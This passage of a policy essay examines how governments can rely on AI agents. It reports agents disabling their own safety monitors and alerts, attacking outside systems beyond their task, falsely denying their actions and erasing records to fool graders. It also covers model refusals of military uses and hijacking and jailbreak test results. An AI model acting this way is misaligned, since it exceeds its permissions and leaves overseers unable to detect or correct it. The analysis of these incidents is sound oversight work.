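This detail makes the cases hard to classify. The agent that stretched "don't send messages" to cover security alerts may just have misunderstood, as a literal-minded new employee might. But it had considered the safeguard first, and a careful employee in doubt would have asked. The false denial is worse, although models also make false statements about their own work by mistake.

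Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not count the cases among its most severe. The company suggested that they might be examples of "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too hard but is not trying to escape oversight, but admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that the company had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

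OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this within about two and a half weeks, but it was less open about another incident. From mid-May its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, and the company knew for weeks without telling the public. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company defended itself by saying the case resembled others it had already shared, and it called for standards on when companies should disclose such incidents. A government that relies on voluntary disclosure learns only about the incidents that companies choose to report.

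### Ramaphosa's proposal to the BRICS countries

Cyril Ramaphosa, South Africa's president, wants evidence that does not depend on the companies. At a September 2026 summit in New Delhi of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, he recommended that the group set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. *Ramaphosa warns against 'reckless' AI approach* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that he also wanted principles for meaningful human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that become stronger as capabilities increase, and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity.

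He based this mainly on what developers themselves say. He argued that the world should listen to their warnings about advanced cyber operations, help with biological weapons, autonomous action and systems that may eventually be difficult to control. He added that some industry leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agree that AI companies should face external checks, audits and government authority. Aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and finance already have such oversight.

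Mzekandaba's article mentions the Hugging Face breach, but Ramaphosa does not in the remarks it quotes. He could hardly have cited the Medicare case, because even Albanese's office had not yet heard of it. His argument therefore rests more on developers' warnings than on incidents. Those warnings carry some weight, since companies do not usually volunteer that their product may become uncontrollable. But a company can also benefit from warnings that make its product sound powerful, and a government that bases its view of the danger on them is still relying on developers. That is a good reason for the independent evaluation Ramaphosa proposed, whether the danger turns out to be greater or smaller than developers say.

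### From the incidents to loss of control

People who see these incidents as a warning of loss of control are making a series of claims, each larger than the last and supported by less evidence.

In reply to the claim that agents knowingly cross limits to finish their tasks, Dubach argues for separating what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. OpenAI gave its models a hacking test with safeguards off, included tasks that may be impossible, and left a way out of the test environment. The company calls this an "outlier scenario". It also reports that in preliminary experiments, running the models with the software and instructions that surround its commercial coding product reduced their tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. This is encouraging for a government department that buys the commercial version.

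The reply is less convincing for the other cases, because the Medicare agent was looking up spending figures and the October agents were doing routine programming. Departments also set impossible tasks without meaning to. Sooner or later one will ask a benefits agent to obtain records that a hospital has lost, and it matters a great deal whether the agent then reports failure or starts looking for passwords.

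The next claim is that this conduct comes from the way developers train models and will therefore recur. OpenAI's own findings about rewards support this claim, and the company says reward hacking is present in all current frontier models. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during tests. The natural reply is that the models were too persistent. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when a tool fails, and an agent can try too hard without having a hidden motive.

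This account of motive is plausible but not very reassuring. Commenting on earlier disclosures by OpenAI, the newsletter thezvi argued that a model that gets round its restrictions to complete a task is showing "the most classic alignment failure of all". The underlying idea, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with quite different goals will find the same steps useful, such as gaining access or avoiding interruption. An agent whose only goal is to finish a benefits claim could have a reason to disable a monitor that slows it down.

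A better reply is that developers can reduce the tendency. In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model might therefore reduce the minister's problem, although OpenAI was testing its own product, and on coding tasks rather than benefit claims.

The claim that agents will act against oversight itself is a larger step. The main evidence for it is the October cases and a finding in OpenAI's August report that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records so that an automated grader would not notice the cheating. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to alter records of the agents' actions changed the logs its graders and monitors used, and that it found little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists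 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in those cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25.

The October cases weaken that reassurance because the agents switched off alerts and removed a monitor. OpenAI still found out, but nobody can count the cases that monitoring missed. This also makes the good news about newer models harder to interpret. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), GPT-6 Astra performs better than its predecessors and is also better at avoiding monitoring. If so, a fall in the number of flags may partly reflect better behaviour and partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitor did not detect.

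The last claim is that people will at some point be unable to stop such a system. None of these incidents went that far. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and by July 25 OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model involved. The agents were seeking test answers or spending data, and OpenAI's account does not describe them trying to stay switched on. The small harm and the successful shutdown make a strong case that this was not loss of control.

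The harm was small, however, largely because the agents happened to enter a portal that held Medicare statistics. Agents that behaved the same way inside a payments system could have reached payments. People were also slow to use the control they had. OpenAI's staff saw warnings in May and June but let the test continue. A model without superhuman abilities can still do damage for several weeks if nobody recognises what it is doing.

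Four or five incidents cannot show whether more capable models will eventually escape control altogether. AISI warns that current safety methods are unproven for such models, which is a reason not to be complacent but does not prove that the models are dangerous. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI calling the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot for us and the world", and that seems about right. The incidents make loss of control more credible than it was at the start of 2026, mainly because they show agents breaking rules without anyone asking them to.

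The minister can act on this without settling the larger question. The department could limit the disability agent to the records for the claim it is handling and give it an easy way to report that it cannot finish. The department should also run the monitoring on a separate system that the agent cannot change.

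## Whether the system serves the government or its supplier

Narrow permissions and independent monitoring protect the department from an agent that departs from its developer's intentions, but not from one that follows those intentions when the developer and the department want different things.

Suppose parliament passes a law that lets the department search disability claimants' bank accounts for undeclared savings. The company that made the agent considers this mass surveillance and has trained its models not to help with it. When a caseworker asks the agent to run the searches, it declines and explains why. The agent is doing what the company trained it to do, and from the company's point of view it is perfectly aligned, but the minister cannot rely on it to carry out the law.

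The company might be right about the searches, and many people would be glad if a supplier refused to help a government they feared. Supplier influence is therefore a more political problem than reliability, since almost nobody wants a benefits agent to make more mistakes.

### Contracts, trained values and the next version

A supplier's most visible influence is the contract, which lists prohibited uses of the model. Both sides can negotiate these terms, but the contract does not physically stop anyone from breaking them. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited two uses of its model, Claude. Yet Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or block a request, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the dispute between them.

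Values trained into a model need no such enforcement, because the model itself refuses requests that conflict with them. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an appeals ruling in the same dispute, describes how Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological weapons and trains it to follow a "constitution" of principles on matters such as privacy and political freedom. Customers mostly learn how these values work in practice by using the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

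The supplier can also change or withdraw the model, overnight if it runs the model on its own computers. On the Pentagon's systems Anthropic hands over a finished model that it cannot reach afterwards, but it still decides how to train the next version and whether to supply it. (A supplier's own government can restrict access too, as Washington did in June 2026 with an export-control order against Anthropic's models.)

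Better contract terms would not remove a value already trained into the minister's AI agent. Even an agent trained to follow all of the department's values would become outdated if its supplier stopped supporting it.

### How a contract negotiation became a blacklisting

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

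In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted to keep its restrictions on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written to address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts.

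Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

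Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. He added that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3, and the department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

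The formal case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, called Anthropic a "hostile party". On March 4, two days after the date on the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

The Justice Department later described a narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. Government lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley.

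### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The older law, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system.

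In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the Section 3252 designation in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a risk. Anthropic said afterwards that it remained focused on working productively with the government, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

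The D.C. Circuit had meanwhile declined in April to pause the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On September 25 they upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

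The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. On free speech, however, the judges considered largely the same events but disagreed about their cause. Lin concluded that the government was making an example of a critic, while Katsas concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term and that the company's support for AI regulation played no part.

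On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not responded by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 act stands until the court takes the case.

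### The government's argument

The government starts from the premise that armed forces must know in advance that their equipment will work when they give a lawful order. This premise applies to every supplier, including makers of fighter jets and AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a mission-critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

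The next premise is that Anthropic's restrictions had already caused such uncertainty. The D.C. Circuit noted that the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. It also cited a dispute over an overseas operation, which press reports in the case identify as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

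Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role" in operations. He later said the company had told the military at a December meeting that it would have to call in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would hear that he had to phone a company for permission during a battle. The worry is reasonable, and it applies to any supplier that limits how customers use its model.

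The government's third premise is that a supplier can build its wishes into the next version. At the May hearing, Katsas said it hardly mattered which model the military was using now, because AI would be "totally different" three months later (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). His opinion adds that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". This premise is probably the strongest part of the government's case, because it holds even if Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery. But it applies to every developer, and in California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

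The majority also held that a supplier's motives are irrelevant under the 2018 act. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that, in the court's reading, to "manipulate" a product means only to arrange or control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function means only to decline to allow it. The court accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions" but held that only its conduct matters. On this reading, any developer that trains a model to refuse anything could be a supply-chain risk, and the secretary chooses which ones to designate.

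Only the premise that the Pentagon cannot trust Anthropic is specific to the company. That premise has some merit, because a company willing to give up a large contract over two uses cares about them and might train its next model accordingly.

But the government undercut this point in California, where it argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model no matter what rights the contract gave the Pentagon. By that reasoning, a rival's signature does not remove the risk either. Signing may at least show willingness, but that is only modest evidence of how a company will train its models years later.

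Finally, the 2018 act allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are "not reasonably available". The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. Lin applied the same requirement in Section 3252 and found nothing in the record about which alternatives the department had considered. A court that accepts a clean break from Anthropic would have trouble requiring the department to take more care with the next supplier.

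### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic says it has no back door or kill switch in the models it delivers. Lin found this undisputed, and it refutes Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Other suppliers can use the same defence if they hand over a finished model, but not if they run the model on their own servers.

Anthropic has responded to the worry about the next version by saying that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. This only partly answers the worry. The tests would probably catch a model that openly refused military work, but they might miss a subtler change, since some models can tell a test from real use.

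Anthropic also argues that a supplier may refuse uses its product cannot safely handle. The argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons, and it would apply to any manufacturer. A company that makes car brakes should say if they would fail on an aircraft, and the customer can test that claim.

The surveillance restriction is harder to defend in this way. Amodei's main concern was that the law had not caught up with the technology, though he also made a point about reliability, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If any supplier may withhold its model from lawful activities that it thinks the law should forbid, a company that objected to contraception could stop a health ministry from using its model in family planning clinics. Some people who admire Anthropic's restriction might not accept that one, even though the same principle would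 justify both.

Anthropic also argues that, whoever is right about surveillance, the Pentagon can buy something else if it dislikes the terms. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, contrasted this option with a damaging label typically reserved for companies from countries the United States treats as adversaries. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the Pentagon did not wind down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

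The government's best response is that cancelling its own contract would leave Claude inside products it buys from other companies. But it had another way to deal with that, since its lawyers said in the California case that, separately from the designation, the Pentagon could tell contractors not to use Claude even as a tool for writing software.

Anthropic's last claim is that the government punished it for speaking out. Any contractor could be in that position. Lin's court asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

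The government's behaviour also makes its fear of Anthropic harder to believe. It threatened to treat the company as indispensable three days before calling it a danger, and in April senior White House officials discussed working with it on Mythos, a new model for cyber defence. The government could fairly distinguish using a model to find software flaws from depending on it in combat, but its lawyers offered no evidence in California to explain the collaboration.

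### The dissent

Henderson had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing. Her dissent depends on how she interprets the word "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges often interpret a general word by the words around it, and she concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. On her reading, the word does not cover a contractor honestly enforcing restrictions it has disclosed, even if the government dislikes them.

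Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words about the threats it had in mind point to a different meaning. The text does give the majority some support, because the 2018 act refers to "any person" where Section 3252 refers to "an adversary", which suggests that Congress wanted to cover more than foreign enemies. But the act could cover more culprits without covering more kinds of acts, since an American company can also commit sabotage.

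Henderson also argued that, under the majority's rule, whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling treats openly stated licensing terms as hostile acts. Its members have a commercial interest in this argument, but the logic is sound. Under Henderson's reading, a supplier can tell in advance whether it would break the rule, because it knows whether it is deceiving its customer. The Pentagon would lose little, since it could still reject any product whose terms it found unacceptable.

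### The order against "woke AI"

The administration had already tried a more general way to control the values that suppliers train into their models. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers the large language models that federal agencies buy and doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers.

The order sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means a model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can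 readily see them.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04 on how agencies should apply the order. An agency must obtain at least the supplier's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and how it was built, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. It can ask for more where it needs to, such as details of the training, bias test results, or changes another company made to the model. Under the order, officials should, where practicable, avoid demanding a model's weights.

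Each agency judges for itself whether a model is neutral, using the supplier's documents and users' complaints, with no official examination. Its contracts must make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment. If a supplier breaks the rules and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

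There is a good case for such a policy. If an agency uses a model to summarise thousands of public comments on a proposed rule, a slight slant in the summaries could influence the rule without anyone noticing. The order also had a real example of inaccuracy behind it, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The policy is fairer than the Anthropic designation in one respect, because it gives every supplier the same rules in advance. It also permits judgements that users can see, so a supplier can often comply by being open about them.

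The main objection is that there is no agreed test for neutrality. Suppose an official asks whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment. A model could give each side equal space, report what most economists think, or decline to take a position, and someone could call any of these answers neutral. Developers have written their own tests. Anthropic's compares how well a model helps with matched requests from the left and the right. OpenAI's also checks, for example, whether a model presents political opinions as its own, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

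The two principles can also conflict. When the evidence favours one party's factual claim, a truthful answer will seem partisan to the other party. The order itself takes a side, because its example of dogma is a cause of the left and it names none of the right. A supplier that faces a vague standard and an expensive penalty may try to guess which answers the current administration wants, and change them after the next election. The order would then have replaced the supplier's influence over the model's values with the government's, without necessarily making the model neutral.

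Requiring suppliers to disclose what they know about a model's values seems more useful than requiring neutrality. An agency can check whether a supplier published its acceptable use policy, and a minister would want to read that policy before buying an AI agent that might refuse to search bank accounts.

### When a model refuses an order that its user calls lawful

Suppose an analyst at an American military base asks a model to combine purchased phone-location data with social media posts and list everyone who attended protests nearby. The model refuses, and the analyst replies that the department's lawyers have approved the request.

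The Pentagon would want the model to comply. In its view, military lawyers, commanders, Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and a supplier should not add its own veto. Hegseth asked only for lawful uses. But the model cannot check what the lawyers said, or whether any lawyers were involved. If the lawyers are wrong, a court may not find out for years, because the people on the list will not know they are on it.

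Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, so it would want the analyst never to ask for the list. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model may refuse openly, as a conscientious objector would, but should not deceive or sabotage the people it works for. The constitution covers general versions of Claude but not necessarily those built for specialised uses. A version built for the military might therefore produce the list, and Anthropic would not know because it cannot see the military's prompts.

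Microsoft took a different approach in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which it published in September 2026 and had not yet used in training. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. If the rules forbid such lists, the model should stop, however insistent the analyst is. If they leave the customer to judge legality, the model should probably comply, because a model that puts human control first has less room to object on its own judgment.

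Keeping an AI system under human control leaves open who controls it. It could be the analyst, the analyst's commander or the people at Microsoft who write the rules. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). The Pentagon and Anthropic could both accept that, but they disagree about whether an authorised person should always be able to make a model start a task.

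The consequences of a refusal also matter. If the model will not compile the list, analysts can do it by hand, and the delay gives someone time to question the order. But if the model controls the base's air defences and will not fire at approaching drones without human approval, because its maker considers it too unreliable to choose targets, the wait could get people at the base killed. Letting it fire without approval could also kill people, since it might mistake a medical helicopter for a drone.

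An "all lawful uses" clause would not make that system reliable, however it was worded. Before buying the system, the Pentagon could require the supplier to list the kinds of orders it will refuse. The Pentagon could then test the system on those orders and name an officer to take over when it refuses. The base commander would then learn about the refusal during a trial instead of during an attack.

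## Whether a foreign state can control or cut off the system

Even after a supplier tells a customer which orders its model will refuse, the supplier may still receive orders from its own government, which is often foreign to the customer. Foreign AI involves four risks that leaders often describe as a single danger: data reaching another state, hidden or slanted behaviour, use of the platform against citizens, and loss of access.

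### What would count as evidence

Suppose the minister's disability agent runs on a model in another country. To judge whether that country's government could obtain claimants' medical records, the minister needs to know where the company stores them and whether a law requires the company to hand them over. Engineers can also monitor where the agent sends its traffic. A minister would be unwise to wait for proof that foreign officials have read a particular file, because getting it usually takes a leak or good intelligence.

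The model might also serve the foreign state by slanting its answers about politics or writing insecure code. Testers can measure an open slant by putting the same questions to models from several countries. But they could easily miss a hidden instruction that takes effect only when a rare phrase appears, so a clean test is weak evidence that none exists.

A state could use the platform against particular people, perhaps by searching an exile's conversations or blackmailing an official who had confided in a chatbot. Evidence of such abuse would have to connect the platform to someone the state harmed, because the existence of stored data shows only that the abuse is possible.

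Loss of access is the easiest problem to prove, because users notice when a service stops. Before that happens, a minister can check whether the supplier's government has the legal power to stop the service and whether it has used that power before.

### Government restrictions on DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a model that it said rivalled ChatGPT at much lower cost. People can use its models through its app or website, or download the weights and run them on their own machines. DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it keeps users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). That article also lists official responses by country. The table adds details from Information Age on Australia, Fortune (2025) on South Korea,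 KSAT's *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025), and, for the United States, Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026).

| Government | What it restricted | Stated grounds |
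|---|---|---|
| Australia, February 2025 | Use on federal government systems and devices | Extensive data collection, and a foreign government's power over the data |
| Taiwan, February 2025 | Use by government departments | Security, censorship, and data ending up in China |
| South Korea, February 2025 | Access on government devices | The way DeepSeek collects user data |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | Use of DeepSeek products in state administration | The firm's duty to cooperate with Chinese authorities |
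| Netherlands, by July 2025 | Civil servants' use of the app | A policy on countries with an offensive cyber programme |
| United States, defence act for 2026 | Use or purchase by the Pentagon | Origin in China; the ban also covers Russian, Iranian and North Korean systems |
| United States, order published October 2026 | Use or purchase by civilian agencies | Data reaching China, intelligence on Americans, and possible malware |

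The Pentagon ban extends to contractors (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025). But most of the measures leave the public free to use DeepSeek, and Australian civil servants can still use it on personal devices that do not connect to government networks. Data protection authorities in Italy and South Korea went further. Italy's blocked the app in January 2025, and South Korea's suspended new downloads for about ten weeks.

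The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, gave unusually detailed reasons for its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025). It cited a 2017 Chinese law that requires every organisation to support national intelligence work, and 2021 rules that require technology companies to report security flaws to the state within two days and forbid them to tell foreigners. DeepSeek's iPhone app sent some data unencrypted, and security analysts had found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. Since 2022, a group linked to Chinese intelligence had also been attacking a network at the Czech foreign ministry.

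NÚKIB therefore concluded that China was "highly likely" to use DeepSeek's products for intelligence. This is a forecast based on law, software flaws and past espionage, rather than on a case of China reading Czech files through DeepSeek, but it is still a sound reason to keep state data off the app. China's foreign ministry responded to South Korea's restrictions by saying that Chinese companies comply with local laws where they operate, GZERO Media reported. However, NÚKIB's concern was that these companies must also obey Chinese laws.

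NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open models if an organisation runs them locally, with no connection to the company's servers. The US Department of Homeland Security's July 2026 order for civilian agencies appears to be broader. It covers outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The department issued the order under the 2018 supply-chain act that the Pentagon had used against Anthropic. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems.

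An agency can block an app quickly, but *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that products built on DeepSeek are hard to track. A supplier may not say which model its software uses, and some agencies do not have a complete list of their own AI systems.

Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called his government's approach "country-agnostic", although the ban names one Chinese company. India's finance ministry was closer to country-agnostic: it asked staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek for official work because either could expose confidential documents.

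### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

A minister cannot learn how DeepSeek's models behave from where the company stores its data. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the models' behavior in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

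The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the cheaper American model in the comparison (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025), cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tried to hijack agents with malicious instructions unrelated to the user's task. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents using American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round safety training, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

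CAISI also asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. DeepSeek V3.1 echoed them in only 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for American models, according to Ticong (2025) in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model that CAISI tested later, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. A ministry that tested Kimi only in English would miss most of the slant.

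The hijacking result is the more worrying one for a benefits office, because a fraudster could use a medical letter to hijack the agent. But any criminal could exploit that weakness, so it is not evidence that China controls the model. CAISI's headline findings do not include a hidden back door.

Critics can object that the evaluator's government is a competitor. President Trump's AI plan directed CAISI to study "adversary" systems, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Bureaus in his department had already banned DeepSeek from staff devices in March 2025, according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. Outsiders cannot rerun the private benchmarks. The political test checked for Beijing's narratives but not Washington's, so an Indian or Canadian official might reasonably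 want a test for both.

CAISI's later work makes deliberate bias less likely. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, but found it cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them to suit the results. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that public hijacking attacks never succeeded against that Chinese model, although it was less resistant than American closed models to CAISI's own attacks.

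An office that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI probably would not have published those findings. Lutnick's comments deserve more suspicion than CAISI's numbers. The GLM-5.2 result also suggests that particular models were easy to hijack, not Chinese AI in general. Because the weights are public, an institute in a third country could check much of this itself.

### Carney's warning and the June cutoff

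The United States is the country most able to cut off its allies' AI. On June 4, 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that foreign AI platforms could be used against Canadians. He said foreign entities could access Canadian data, sell products that "shape Canadian lives without reflecting our values" and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage, while Canada lacked the leverage to push back. Earlier in the year, he had accused dominant powers such as the United States of using economic integration to bully smaller countries, according to ABC News' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026).

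Carney warned about what dependence makes possible, and the remarks ABC News quotes include no case of a platform harming a Canadian. The dependence itself is easier to document. His government's AI strategy, which he launched that day, notes that Canadian companies store sensitive data abroad and that government operations rely on infrastructure Canada does not own.

Carney promised a public AI supercomputer and a law to better protect data and privacy. The government would build key capabilities at home "whenever possible" and otherwise work with trusted allies or buy existing products. It also proposed a coalition of democracies that would pool research, talent, computing power and purchasing. The public would get free courses, partly to help people recognise bias and misinformation.

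Just over a week later, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing security concerns. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it disabled the models worldwide, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the ban a "wake-up call" and urged Europeans to support domestic companies such as Mistral. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said more mildly that the Commission was assessing the practical consequences and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

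SiliconANGLE expected the ban to push allies towards domestic suppliers, which would be a reasonable response. The order clearly affected what allied politicians said, but it has not been shown to change what their governments bought. None of these politicians announced a contract or a budget. Carney had announced Canada's supercomputer before the order, so it does not count as a response. Better evidence would be a health service that moved a contract to Mistral, or a government that spent more on computing than it had planned in early June.

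The immediate damage may have been too small to force a change. The two models had been out for only days, so few hospitals can have depended on them yet, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. But the order showed that Washington would cut off its allies with almost no warning, which is a better reason to prepare than any Carney could have cited on June 4.

### Testing "sovereign AI" on Canada

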